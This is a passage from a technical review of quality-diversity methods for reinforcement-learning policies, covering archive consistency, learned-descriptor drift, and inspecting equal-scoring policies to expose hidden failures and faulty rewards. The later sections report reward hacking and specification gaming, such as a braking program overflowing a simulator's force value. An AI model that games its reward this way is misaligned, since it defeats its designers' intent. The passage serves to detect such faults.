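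Clustering gives a more readable summary. It could show that one policy's 50 rollouts split evenly between two groups, while another's split 49 to 1. The user has to decide how far apart two groups must be to count as separate, and some clustering methods discard isolated points as noise. A tester should keep those points, since an isolated rollout may be the failure they are looking for.

A third option is to store the most extreme rollouts, such as the one farthest from the policy's typical embedding. If a failure lies at distance D from that embedding, the largest distance is D however rare the failure is, provided that it occurs in the sample. But the largest distance tends to grow with the number of rollouts, so it is comparable only between policies with the same number. Storing the extremes also selects the encoder's worst errors, so someone would have to watch the stored rollouts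 before treating them as failures.

Statistics that resist outliers can miss rare failures. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) lists several that researchers use for descriptors, including the median, the sample closest to the median, and the most frequent value. None of them moves when one rollout in 50 fails. A median taken on each coordinate separately may also resemble no actual rollout. If a third of the rollouts lie at (1, 0, 0), a third at (0, 1, 0) and a third at (0, 0, 1), this median is (0, 0, 0). Flageat and Cully acknowledge this limitation in their own measurements, but they rejected a possible substitute, the geometric median, as too slow.

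### Selecting for consistency

For someone who wants to use an archive to control a robot, an erratic policy is a nuisance. The archive promises a certain behaviour, and the policy delivers it only some of the time. Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023), in *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, introduced MAP-Elites Low-Spread to address this. They define the spread of a policy as the average distance between the descriptors of its rollouts, taken over all pairs:

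spread(π) = average of dist(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The search differs from ordinary MAP-Elites in three ways:

1. It runs each policy ten times and uses the average score.
2. It assigns the policy to the cell that its rollouts reach most often, so a policy can't end up in a cell that it never reaches.
3. It replaces the policy in a filled cell only if the new one has both a higher score and a lower spread.

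Macé and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with hand-written descriptors. For a four-legged Ant on a plane 30 units wide, the descriptor was final position. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, it was the share of time that each foot touched the ground. The policies themselves were deterministic, and only the starting state varied. To measure accuracy, the study chose targets throughout the descriptor space, ran the policy stored nearest to each target ten times, and averaged the distance between target and result. A further baseline, MAP-Elites-sampling, ran each policy several times to estimate its descriptor more accurately but did not select for low spread. The table gives means over five seeds:

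| Method | Ant: spread | Ant: distance from target | HalfCheetah: spread | HalfCheetah: distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 3.76 | 6.38 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MAP-Elites-sampling | 4.50 | 5.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| MAP-Elites Low-Spread | 2.33 | 3.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Repeated runs alone improved accuracy somewhat, but on Ant the policies had an even higher spread than those from ordinary MAP-Elites. Selecting for low spread roughly halved the distance from the target on Ant. It also made the policies move more steadily, although the descriptor recorded only their final position.

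Macé and colleagues then ran every policy in their HalfCheetah archives ten more times and sorted the policies into new, empty archives. Both methods had originally filled all the cells. After the new runs, ordinary MAP-Elites filled 43% of them and the low-spread version 55%. The best score fell from 1,226 to 770 in the ordinary archive and from 992 to 730 in the low-spread archive. An archive built on single runs can thus greatly exaggerate the variety and quality of its policies. The low-spread archive shrank too, probably because a search that tries a huge number of candidates still tends to keep those that were lucky in all ten runs.

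Strict selection for consistency can also hinder the search. In the 2024 study, Flageat and colleagues tested MAP-Elites Low-Spread on an artificial task in which policies with intermediate scores were inconsistent, while better ones were consistent again. The method often got stuck because it rejected the inconsistent policies that led to the better ones. On a simulated Ant, methods that ran every candidate 32 times also did badly. They suspect that reliable walkers are rare in this task and that the search can reach them only through policies that tend to fall over.

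Their own replacement rule is more flexible. The user sets two tolerances, δ_f for the score and δ_r for consistency, and a new policy replaces the old one if any of these conditions holds:

- Its score is higher by at least δ_f.
- Its score and its consistency are both at least as high.
- Its score is lower by no more than δ_f, but its consistency is higher by at least δ_r.

On a simulated Walker, methods with such tolerances had higher QD scores than earlier methods, even after 512 new runs of each policy. On a six-legged robot the advantage was less certain.

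### When the erratic policy is the interesting one

*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) states the usual preference that, if two policies perform equally well, the search should favour the more reproducible one. The delivery robot that never trespasses and the one that trespasses in one episode out of ten both score 0.80, so a search that follows this rule keeps the first and discards the second. An operator wants this result, but a tester loses the only evidence in that cell that a robot with a good score sometimes enters the forbidden area.

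Ordinary MAP-Elites doesn't solve this problem, even though it tends to accumulate erratic policies. It runs each policy once and files it by its behaviour in that run, so a robot that trespasses only occasionally would usually be archived as careful.

Flageat and colleagues also propose a method that keeps several policies per cell, each with a different trade-off between score and consistency. It would still drop the robot that occasionally trespasses, because the careful robot has the same score and is more consistent.

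A tester could instead make inconsistency part of the descriptor, so that erratic and consistent policies no longer compete for the same cell. Suppose the occasional trespasser spends 40% of its time inside the ropes in one rollout out of ten and none in the others. Its average share is 4%, which puts it in the same cell as the careful robot on a grid cut into thirds. But its standard deviation is 0.12, while the careful robot's is 0, so the archive would keep both if it had another axis for standard deviation, divided at 0.1. This proposed axis would multiply the number of cells, and each policy would need enough rollouts to be placed in the right one. With only ten rollouts, the occasional trespasser would have a 35% chance of never trespassing and so being placed in the careful robot's cell.

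## How is the archive filled, and what keeps it usable when the encoder changes?

TeLAPA builds one archive for each task an agent learns. It starts from a policy trained on that task, tests slightly altered copies, and keeps the successful ones whose descriptors are far enough apart. But the encoder that produces the descriptors keeps training as new tasks arrive, so the descriptors of older policies go out of date unless the system recomputes them.

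### From one trained policy to an archive

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the first policy. TeLAPA runs this policy for 50 episodes, computes its descriptor and stores it as the archive's first entry. As *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* describes, the system then repeats a variant of the MAP-Elites loop 1,000 times:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
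2. Copy it and add random noise to the copy's weights. The noise has an initial scale of 0.05, which adapts from parent to copy.
3. Run the copy for 50 episodes and record its average return, success rate and rollouts.
4. Encode the rollouts, average the embeddings and normalise the result to get the descriptor.
5. Discard the copy if its success rate is not above a threshold. Otherwise, insert it if its descriptor is far enough from those already stored.
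6. Adjust the required distance to steer the archive towards its target size.

Suppose the first policy is the careful delivery robot and the success threshold is 90%. A copy that cuts through the ropes and reaches the dock in 48 of 50 episodes passes the threshold, and it enters the archive if the encoder places it far enough from the careful robot. A copy that gets stuck in half its episodes stays out, however unusual its route. Ordinary MAP-Elites would keep that copy if its cell were empty. TeLAPA's threshold suits a system that needs good starting points for later tasks, but it excludes policies that often fail, which a tester may want to see.

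Testing 1,000 candidates for 50 episodes each takes 50,000 episodes per archive, or 250,000 for five tasks. With a limit of 640 steps per episode, each archive takes up to 32 million steps. For simulated walking robots, TeLAPA used only 200 candidates and five episodes each, or 1,000 episodes per archive. This makes the descriptors noisier, because a mean over five episodes has about 3.2 times the sampling error of a mean over 50.

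Even 1,000 candidates is a small number for this kind of search. The gait archive for the six-legged robot took 40 million evaluations. TeLAPA's archive covers the neighbourhood of one trained policy, so it will lack behaviours that small changes to the policy's weights can't produce.

### Holding the archive to a target size

TeLAPA has a target of 256 policies per archive and a maximum of 384. To reach the target, it has to accept about one candidate in four. The minimum spacing starts at 0.10 and adapts. The archive stayed sparse in one of the five MiniGrid tasks, where the agent must clear a blocked door before unlocking it. Success on this task was low even with the full method, so few candidates probably passed the threshold.

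AURORA has a simple rule for adapting the spacing d. If N is the current number of policies and N* the target, then at every iteration

d ← d · [1 + K · (N − N*)]

The spacing increases, making entry harder, when the archive is above its target size, and decreases when the archive is below it. In the maze, Grillotti and Cully used a target of 10,000 policies and K = 0.000005, so the spacing grows by 1% per iteration when the archive holds 12,000.

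The new spacing applies only to new policies until the system repacks the archive by taking every policy out and inserting it again under the current rule. AURORA did this every ten iterations. If the archive stayed at 12,000 policies for 500 iterations without repacking, the spacing would grow about 145-fold, and the next repacking would delete nearly all of them. Grillotti and Cully observed a milder version of this problem when they repacked every 500 iterations: coverage dropped sharply at times and ended significantly lower than with repacking every ten.

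An older version of AURORA instead calculated the spacing from the volume of the smallest sphere around all the descriptors. This estimate became unreliable above four dimensions: the air-hockey archive stayed almost empty, while the archives for the other two tasks alternated between overfilling and mass deletion. Controlling the archive's size directly worked at every dimension tested, which matters for an eight-number descriptor like TeLAPA's.

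### Why stored coordinates go out of date

Retraining changes the encoder's weights, so the same rollout gets a different embedding. Suppose an encoder places the careful delivery robot at (0, 1) and the trespassing robot at (1, 0), and retraining swaps the two axes. A new trespassing robot now gets the descriptor (0, 1). If the archive still lists the careful robot at its old coordinates, it rejects the new robot as an exact copy of the careful one.

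Recomputing both stored descriptors fully solves this case, because the swap leaves the distance between the two robots unchanged. But retraining usually also stretches some parts of the latent space and compresses others, so two policies that were far enough apart may end up too close together even after their descriptors are recomputed.

Out-of-date coordinates also affect how TeLAPA chooses a small pool of stored policies to try on a new task. It starts with one that scored highly on its own task, then repeatedly adds the policy farthest in latent space from those already chosen. If the coordinates came from different versions of the encoder, the pool could fill up with near-duplicates. TeLAPA gives each policy in the pool a short training run on the new task, keeps those whose final success is close to the best, and ranks them by final success and speed of improvement. It then starts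 the main training from the top-ranked policy's original weights.

AutoQD largely avoids this problem because its random waves never change. It periodically refits only the linear formula that turns a 100-number embedding into a four-number descriptor, so the new descriptor can be computed from the stored embedding. TeLAPA has to keep the rollouts themselves and pass them through the new encoder.

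Retraining the encoder less often doesn't solve the problem either. Grillotti and Cully found that AURORA's coverage for the six-legged robot fell significantly when the gaps between encoder updates were long. Much of the archive can change during a long gap, so the next update moves the descriptors further.

### Maintenance between tasks

TeLAPA updates the encoder after each task. It draws on two banks of recorded rollouts, grouped into sets that each come from one policy evaluation. The replay bank holds a broad sample of past behaviour. The anchor bank holds reference behaviours, mainly from sets with a success rate of at least 50%. If the two banks together contain fewer than 32 sets, TeLAPA skips the update. Otherwise it proceeds as follows:

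1. Make a frozen copy of the encoder, called the teacher. The version that goes on training is the student.
2. Train the student for 700 steps on a mixture of anchor and replay rollouts.
3. Refit the normaliser, the median and interquartile range that put the eight numbers on a common scale.
4. Re-embed every stored policy by passing its saved rollouts through the new encoder and normaliser. If too many policies in an archive lack saved rollouts, run those policies again on their original task.
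5. Repack each archive to restore the minimum spacing and the size limit.

The student's loss adds a distillation term to the contrastive loss:

L = w₁ · L_contrast + w₂ · L_distill

L_distill = (1/nd) · Σᵢ ‖z̄ᵢ − z̄ᵢ′‖² + λ · (1/n) · Σᵢ (‖zᵢ‖ − ‖zᵢ′‖)²

Here zᵢ is the student's embedding of anchor rollout i, and zᵢ′ is the teacher's. A bar marks a vector rescaled to length 1, n is the number of anchor rollouts in the batch, and d = 8 is the number of coordinates. The left sum penalises changes in direction, and the right sum penalises changes in length, which the contrastive loss ignores. In the main experiments, w₁, w₂ and λ were all 1.

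Suppose the teacher's embedding of a rollout is (3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has length 5. If the student moves it to (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), a turn of about 16 degrees, the penalty is 0.08 / 8 = 0.01. Reversing its direction gives a penalty of 4 / 8 = 0.5, and stretching it from length 5 to 6 gives a penalty of 1. For embeddings of this size, the loss therefore penalises stretching much more than turning. For embeddings of length 1, the penalty for the same 20% stretch would be only 0.04.

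Distillation slows drift but can't stop it. TeLAPA makes a new teacher at each update, so small changes can add up. If every update turned an embedding by 5 degrees in the same direction, it would move 45 degrees after nine updates, though each step would be penalized only slightly. The distillation term also covers only anchor rollouts. Sets in which most episodes fail seldom qualify as anchors, so their embeddings are freer to move. That matters little for transfer, but it could make failures harder to compare over time.

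The normaliser can change distances even when the encoder stays the same. Suppose two policies differ on only one coordinate, by 0.12, and more varied behaviour on a new task doubles that coordinate's interquartile range. The policies are then 0.06 apart, so repacking with a minimum spacing of 0.10 would delete one of them, although neither has changed. TeLAPA saves a snapshot of each archive before maintenance, so researchers could still recover the deleted policy.

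### Whether maintenance improves results

*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* compared the full system with a version that kept the encoder fixed and switched off maintenance. The main sequence had five MiniGrid tasks, from walking to a named object to finding a hidden key in an obstructed maze. The agent went through the sequence twice, with new layouts the second time. Two further experiments changed the order of the tasks, one added three more tasks, and one gave a bonus reward during training for exploring. The table shows mean success rates over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

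| Task sequence | With maintenance | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main order, 10 visits | 0.706 ± 0.08 | 0.507 ± 0.10 |
| Reverse order, 10 visits | 0.903 ± 0.04 | 0.890 ± 0.04 |
| Scrambled order, 10 visits | 0.927 ± 0.04 | 0.915 ± 0.04 |
| Longer sequence, 16 visits | 0.687 ± 0.06 | 0.573 ± 0.03 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.681 ± 0.08 | 0.668 ± 0.09 |

Maintenance clearly helped in the main order and in the longer sequence, where the confidence intervals don't overlap. In the main order, much of the gain came on return visits to hard tasks. Success was 0.99 with maintenance and 0.51 without it on the obstructed maze, and 0.36 and 0.15 on the blocked door.

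In the other three experiments, the differences were between 0.012 and 0.013, far smaller than the uncertainty. The fixed encoder already reached about 0.9 in the reverse and scrambled orders, which left little room for improvement. That doesn't explain the exploration bonus result, where both versions stayed below 0.7. The benefit of maintenance evidently depends on conditions that these experiments don't identify.

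The comparison also can't show whether distillation or re-embedding is necessary. A fixed encoder never makes stored coordinates go out of date, so the experiment tests whether updating and maintaining an encoder is better than leaving it alone. Testing either remedy would require retraining the encoder without that step. None of the reported ablations does this, and the paper leaves the separate role of maintenance to future work. Its tests on walking robots had no fixed-encoder version.

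### Steps, time and memory

All methods had the same budget for ordinary PPO training. The table compares what they used beyond or including that budget, with "fine-tuning" meaning that a single policy simply continued training from task to task:

| Method | Extra environment steps | Total time | Peak memory | Extra stored data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 15.4 hours | 10.0 GB | 0 |
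| TeLAPA, fixed encoder | 116.3 million | 18.8 hours | 52.0 GB | 189 MB |
| TeLAPA with maintenance | 86.3 million | 20.1 hours | 53.3 GB | 140 MB |

TeLAPA took 30% longer than fine-tuning and needed more than five times as much memory. Of its 20.1 hours, filling the archives took 3.0, choosing starting policies 2.2 and maintaining the encoder 2.6. The version with a fixed encoder needed almost as much memory, so most of the extra memory came from the archive system rather than from maintaining the encoder.

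The fixed-encoder version used more environment steps, even though it was designed to do less work. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* attributes this to weaker policies, since a failing MiniGrid agent often runs until the time limit. The number of steps needed to build an archive therefore depends on how well the candidates perform as well as on how many there are.

### When early policies shape the latent space

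Up-to-date coordinates don't help much if the encoder has learned the wrong distinctions. AURORA trains its encoder on the policies in its archive, and early in a search most of these are poor and much alike. The encoder learns to tell these early policies apart, then maps novel behaviours found later into small regions of the latent space. Coiffard and colleagues call this problem initialisation bias.

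If most early delivery robots spin near their starting point, the encoder learns to represent the speed and direction of the spin. When later robots cross the hall, the encoder may give almost the same code to a route around the ropes and a route through them. The archive then keeps only one of these policies, so the next round of training contains no example of the difference. Re-embedding the archive can't help, because the other policy has been discarded.

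TeLAPA is less exposed to poor early policies because it starts from a trained policy and stores only successful ones. But replay and distillation limit drift by preserving the structure that the encoder learned on earlier tasks, so they could prolong the bias if that structure suits later tasks badly. No published experiment tests this.

*Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2021) argues that a single learned descriptor can bias the search towards the behaviours it captures and away from others. To reduce this bias, its method, MC-AURORA, uses several encoders and maintains several archives with different descriptors. If the archives share every new policy, good ones tend to spread to all of them, which may improve performance but reduces overall diversity. Alternatively, each new policy can be offered to one archive at a time.

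AURORA-XCon, which also trains its encoder with a triplet loss based on scores, uses extinction events instead. Every 50 iterations, it keeps a random 5% of the archive plus the best policy and deletes the rest. This reduces a full archive of 1,024 policies to about 50. The search then refills the archive, so the encoder trains mostly on newer behaviour.

Extinction may also favour policies whose descendants spread quickly. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) argued in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution* that a lineage is more likely to survive repeated extinctions if it can rapidly expand into vacated niches. Simulated extinctions increased this ability in two computational models of evolved behaviour.

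Coiffard and colleagues tested AURORA with and without extinction events, using both the original reconstruction loss and the triplet loss. In the Kheperax maze, extinctions reduced the number of evaluations needed to reach the goal with either loss. In AntMaze, the triplet-loss version did better with extinctions. Only the two running tasks showed no significant effect.

The difference between tasks is consistent with initialisation bias, because early policies in a maze tend to get stuck in the same dead ends. But the experiment measured the best score and the time to reach the goal, not the latent space. More adaptable lineages could have produced the same gains without any improvement in the encoder.

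The deletions are a serious drawback for a tester because they can remove the only example of an unusual behaviour. A practical compromise would be to copy the archive before each extinction and re-embed all the copies with the final encoder. This is a proposal, and it would require storing every deleted policy's rollouts.

### Importing policies from other archives

A search can also get more variety by borrowing from archives built for other tasks. In TeLAPA's experiment with imported parents, the system ranked the candidates by

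distance to the nearest policy in the current archive + λ · normalised score on the original task

This favours policies in poorly covered parts of the latent space while avoiding very weak ones. The table gives the results over 20 runs. A task counts as learned if success right after training reaches at least 90% of the average best success of policies trained from scratch, subject to a minimum threshold:

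| Chance of importing a parent | Mean success | Share of tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.706 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.636 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.638 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.598 ± 0.09 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |

Mean success also fell at the two lower rates of importing, again with overlapping confidence intervals. Those rates may have helped the agent learn slightly more tasks, but that difference is well within the uncertainty too. The results only suggest that diversity has to fit the target task, though *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* treats them as proof. They also concern success on a sequence of tasks, so a tester looking for unfamiliar behaviour might still benefit from imported parents.

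The results with an exploration bonus support the same conclusion. During training, the agent received an extra reward of β/√N for a state it had visited N times in that episode, where β scales the bonus. With the bonus, TeLAPA's mean success changed little, from 0.706 to 0.681, but its share of tasks learned fell from 0.50 to 0.32. A method that keeps one policy and shrinks its weights and adds noise between tasks improved from 0.586 to 0.724 with the same bonus.

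## What can a set of diverse policies show that a reward score hides?

An archive can hold hundreds of policies with almost the same score. A tester can't tell from the score which ones drive through a roped-off area, and watching them all would take too long. The tester can use distances between descriptors to select a few policies whose behaviour is unusual for their score.

### An inspection procedure

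Researchers have published parts of the following procedure, but the full sequence is a proposal:

1. Gather policies with nearly equal scores.
2. Record the same number of rollouts of each policy from the same starting conditions, embed them and average the embeddings.
3. For each pair of policies, compute the score gap and the behaviour distance. Flag the pairs whose distance is large for their gap.
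4. Watch several rollouts of both policies in each flagged pair.
5. Name what differs.
6. Write a measure of that difference and compute it for every policy.

Suppose three delivery robots are scored by the fraction of episodes in which they reach the dock. Robot A has a score of 0.92 and a mean embedding of (0.1, 0.2), robot B has 0.91 and (0.2, 0.1), and robot C has 0.90 and (2.1, 1.7). The distance between the mean embeddings of B and C is √(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.48.

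| Pair | Score gap | Behaviour distance | Distance divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 14 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 2.48 | 248 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 2.50 | 125 |

A and B differ in score by as much as B and C do, but B and C are about 18 times as far apart in behaviour as A and B. The tester watches C next to B and sees that C drives through the ropes. The new measure is the share of time inside the ropes, which might be 0 for A and B and 0.4 for C. The tester can now compute it for every policy in the archive, including those nobody has watched.

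The ratio in the last column is unreliable when two scores are close. It is undefined when they are equal, and with 50 episodes per policy a success rate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.04, so gaps of 0.01 are mostly noise. It is safer to treat all scores within a chosen band as tied and rank the pairs by distance alone. The tester also needs to know how large a distance can arise by chance, and can estimate this by splitting each policy's rollouts into two halves and measuring the distance between their averages.

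An archive of 256 policies has 32,640 pairs, so even a ranked list of pairs can be long. To illustrate what AutoQD had found without comparing every pair, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis kept the best-scoring 20% of each archive, started with the top policy, and repeatedly added the policy farthest from those already chosen until they had ten. They then watched the rollouts. On BipedalWalker they identified five ways of moving, including smooth hopping, long steps with the front leg, and sitting on the back leg while the front leg pulled the robot along. On HalfCheetah, the policies differed mainly in how fast and how often the joints moved. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis chose the clearest examples by hand, so the exercise doesn't measure how often a large distance corresponds to a visible difference.

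### Policies with similar returns that behave differently

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* is the closest published test of this idea. In it, Mone and colleagues examined policies trained on several objectives at once. Each policy has one return per objective, such as speed or energy use. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto set, and their returns form the Pareto front. A user normally chooses a trade-off from the front without seeing how the policies behave.

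Training a Pareto set rewards different trade-offs between objectives, and any difference in behaviour is a by-product. A quality-diversity search selects directly for distant embeddings, so large distances will be more common in its archive, and more of them may come from encoder errors. Nobody has tested the diagnostics on such an archive.

The paper defines objective-behaviour misalignment by two conditions. Some policies are close neighbours in returns but not in behaviour, or the reverse. In addition, the ratio of behaviour distance to objective distance varies widely between neighbouring pairs. Two measures, trustworthiness and continuity, cover the first condition. Both use the formula

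Q(S₁ → S₂) = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r₁(i, j) − k)

N is the number of policies. The inner sum covers each policy j that is among the k nearest neighbours of policy i in space S₂ but not in space S₁, and r₁(i, j) is j's rank among i's neighbours in S₁. If j is i's twelfth-nearest neighbour in S₁ and k is 2, j adds 10 to the sum.

Trustworthiness is Q(objectives → behaviour), which falls when policies that behave alike have dissimilar returns. Continuity is Q(behaviour → objectives), which falls when policies with similar returns behave differently, so it matters more to someone who suspects that a score hides differences in behaviour. Both equal 1 when each policy has the same neighbours in both spaces. The formula implies that two unrelated spaces would give about 0.5 on average.

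Mone and colleagues first used two versions of Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time taken to reach it. In the smooth version, the treasures lie along a descending curve, so a small change in returns means a small change in route. In the left-right version, treasures on opposite sides of the start give similar returns. The researchers compared the learned embeddings with a manual one that counted net moves to the right and moves down. They then turned to two simulated robots, HalfCheetah with two objectives and the one-legged Hopper with three:

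| Task | Embedding | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right treasure | Manual | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left-right treasure | Learned | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth treasure | Manual | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smooth treasure | Learned | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | Learned | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper | Learned | 0.945 | 0.951 |

In the left-right version, similarity in return predicted which policies behaved alike about as well as chance. The learned embeddings led to the same conclusion as the manual ones, and both measures were at least 0.98 when the two kinds of embedding were compared directly. But the researchers designed this version to be misaligned, so the result shows that the method can detect a known problem, not how common the problem is.

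The near-perfect values for the two robots don't rule out misleading pairs, because both measures are averages over the whole set. Hopper had 160 policies. With k = 2, if one policy's two nearest neighbours in returns included the policy farthest from it in behaviour, continuity would fall by only 157/50,080, or about 0.003. A tester looking for a few odd policies therefore needs to examine individual pairs.

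For this, the paper orders the policies along the Pareto front and makes a scatter plot of consecutive pairs, with objective distance on the horizontal axis and behaviour distance on the vertical axis. Pairs in the upper left, which the paper calls the critical region, have similar returns but different behaviour. Because the plot includes only consecutive pairs, the Hopper plot shows 159 of the 12,720 possible pairs. With three objectives there is no natural order, and the ordering rule sometimes places policies from distant parts of the front next to each other.

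The researchers then rendered five episodes of each policy in selected pairs. On Hopper, they could see the differences easily:

| Pair | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 51 | Keeps a rigid posture and rarely bends the leg | Stays upright by bending the leg regularly |
| 52 and 53 | Lifts the foot and delays before hopping | Plants the foot hard and keeps the leg fairly straight |
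| 83 and 84 | Jumps aggressively and often loses balance | Makes smaller movements that preserve balance |
| 116 and 117 | Advances cautiously | Jumps high and then falls forward |

The last two pairs come closest to what a tester wants, because losing balance is a recognisable failure and the returns barely indicated it. But the researchers describe only pairs they had already flagged. To measure how much flagging improves on picking pairs at random, they would also need unflagged pairs, and viewers who don't know which are which. Five episodes are also too few to catch rare failures reliably. A fall that happens in one episode out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

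The difference between policies 50 and 51 is harder to name than the table suggests. The paper also describes policy 50 as lunging forward with its torso using large actions, while policy 51 moves more smoothly. This description and the one above may both be accurate, but they would lead to different measures, one of action size and the other of leg angle. This is a good reason to end the procedure with a measurement instead of a description.

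HalfCheetah gave a weaker result. The researchers selected policies 12 and 13 as an extreme case, but the differences between them were not immediately apparent to a human observer. Behaviour distances on HalfCheetah went up to only about 0.3 or 0.4, compared with 2 on Hopper. The most distant pair in a set may still behave alike if all the policies in the set do. The difference could also be real but hard to see, for instance in the forces at the joints, in which case measuring it would again be more reliable than watching.

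### When similar scores point to a faulty reward

If two policies have the same score and a person clearly prefers one of them, the reward probably lacks a term. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account of how a substitute reward can mislead. Let J₁ be the expected return under the reward in use and J₂ the expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

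J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

So the answer depends on which policies are in the set. Suppose the true reward for the delivery robots also subtracts 0.05 for every second inside the ropes:

| Robot | Total time | Time inside ropes | Reward in use | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 s | 0 s | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Slow and careful | 25 s | 0 s | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trespassing | 20 s | 8 s | 0.80 | 0.40 |

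If the set contains only the two careful robots, the rewards agree perfectly and the fault is invisible. Adding the trespassing robot exposes it, because that robot beats the slow one under the reward in use but loses to it under the true reward. The careful and trespassing robots alone don't satisfy the definition, since they tie under the reward in use, but the inspection procedure would still flag them.

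Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. A reward can therefore look faultless on a small set of policies and fail on a larger one, which is a reason to test it on policies that behave in many different ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired reward is not hackable relative to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward, so a third policy could still reveal a conflict.

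No published study appears to have used an archive of diverse, high-scoring policies to expose a faulty reward. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) comes close. Its method learns a reward from a user's judgements and synthesises behaviour that the learned reward rates highly, so that the user can correct mistakes before the agent is deployed. In a navigation task, this reduced the share of neutral or unsafe states that the learned reward classified as good. The baselines wrongly learned to reward continued movement up and to the right after passing the goal. But because the method searches for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, it might miss a trespassing robot that scores the same as a careful one. An archive with a suitable descriptor would keep both.

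Many anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also concern faulty scores. In one, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. In another, a program for braking aircraft on a carrier deck applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero. In both cases, inspecting the best-scoring solution was enough to reveal the fault. A diverse set of solutions is more useful when a bad solution scores no better than a good one, because its score does not stand out.

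Two of the anecdotes do involve diversity. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper and used MAP-Elites to find ways of moving a box to as many places as possible. They expected clumsy pushing, but the arm struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open and made it close around the box. The second is the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Both archives corrected a belief about what the robot could do, but neither exposed a faulty reward.

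The elbow-walking robot also shows an advantage of hand-written descriptors. The researchers knew something strange had happened because the filled cell stood for zero foot contact. In a learned latent space, the same gait would be one more unlabelled point, and someone would have to choose to view it. Only a close look would reveal that the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the way the robot got onto its back didn't count.

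### Similar scores, different results elsewhere

Differences that don't matter on one task can matter on another. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* tested this by taking policies from TeLAPA's archive for one task, the source, and giving them a short training run on another, the target. It called a policy "good enough" if its source score was at least a fraction γ of the top score. For each pair of tasks, the transfer gap was

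gap = (best target result in the good-enough set) − (target result of the top source scorer)

The top scorer belongs to the good-enough set, so the gap can't be negative. It was positive in 35.5% of the task pairs, where keeping only the top scorer would have meant discarding a policy that did better on the new task.

The comparison favours the archive because it sets the best of several measurements against a single one. If ten policies had identical ability and their measured results differed only by chance, the top source scorer would come out best on the target one time in ten, so the gap would be positive 90% of the time. Ties reduce this effect, for example when every policy fails or every policy succeeds, so it is hard to say how much of the 35.5% is due to chance. Running the apparent winner and the top scorer on fresh episodes would settle this. The paper also gives no value for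 γ, which determines how far below the top score a policy may fall and still count as competent.

A second analysis measured how widely the good-enough policies were spread in the latent space. It took the radius around the top scorer that contained three quarters of them and divided it by the distance from the top scorer to the farthest candidate of any quality. The median ratio was 0.792, so the good-enough policies were not all near-copies of the top scorer. But TeLAPA chooses its candidates to be far apart, which probably accounts for part of the spread.

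Most policies close to the top scorer in the latent space transferred about as well as it did, but some did clearly better and others clearly worse. This is evidence that the source score misses something that matters for transfer. It is weaker evidence for the descriptor, since neighbours in the latent space should behave alike. Because every policy trained briefly on the target task, the results also partly reflect how well its network learns, which may have little to do with its behaviour on the source task.

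Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the physics instead of the task. They took the collections that AutoQD and five other methods had produced for BipedalWalker and tested them with different amounts of ground friction and different robot masses, without further training. The table gives the area under the curve of the best policy's return across each range of conditions, so higher values mean that good performance persisted:

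| Method | Friction | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 1,430 | 296 |
| AURORA | 1,309 | 261 |
| LSTM AURORA | 1,226 | 272 |
| DvD-ES | 1,204 | 114 |
| SMERL | 496 | 71 |
| Hand-written descriptors | 30 | 13 |

AutoQD did best on both, but diversity is only one possible reason. Its archive was much larger than the ten policies of DvD-ES or SMERL, and a larger collection is more likely to contain a policy that does well by chance. With ten policies, DvD-ES still reached 84% of AutoQD's value for friction. The search that used hand-written descriptors hardly walked under normal conditions, so its low values don't show how well varied policies adapt.

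The full distributions show that many of AutoQD's policies failed when the physics changed, and their average return was generally lower than that of the DvD-ES policies. But AutoQD also consistently had the most policies that still reached at least 90% of the best return any method had achieved under normal conditions. At a threshold of 70%, LSTM AURORA had more than AutoQD across much of the range.

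Testers can also separate policies with equal scores by altering the physics. Two walkers might both earn 200 on normal ground, while on ice one earns 190 and the other 20. The published results don't match policies by their original score, so they can't show how often this happens. A tester could run the comparison on any set of policies with nearly equal scores and add each policy's score on ice as a new measure.

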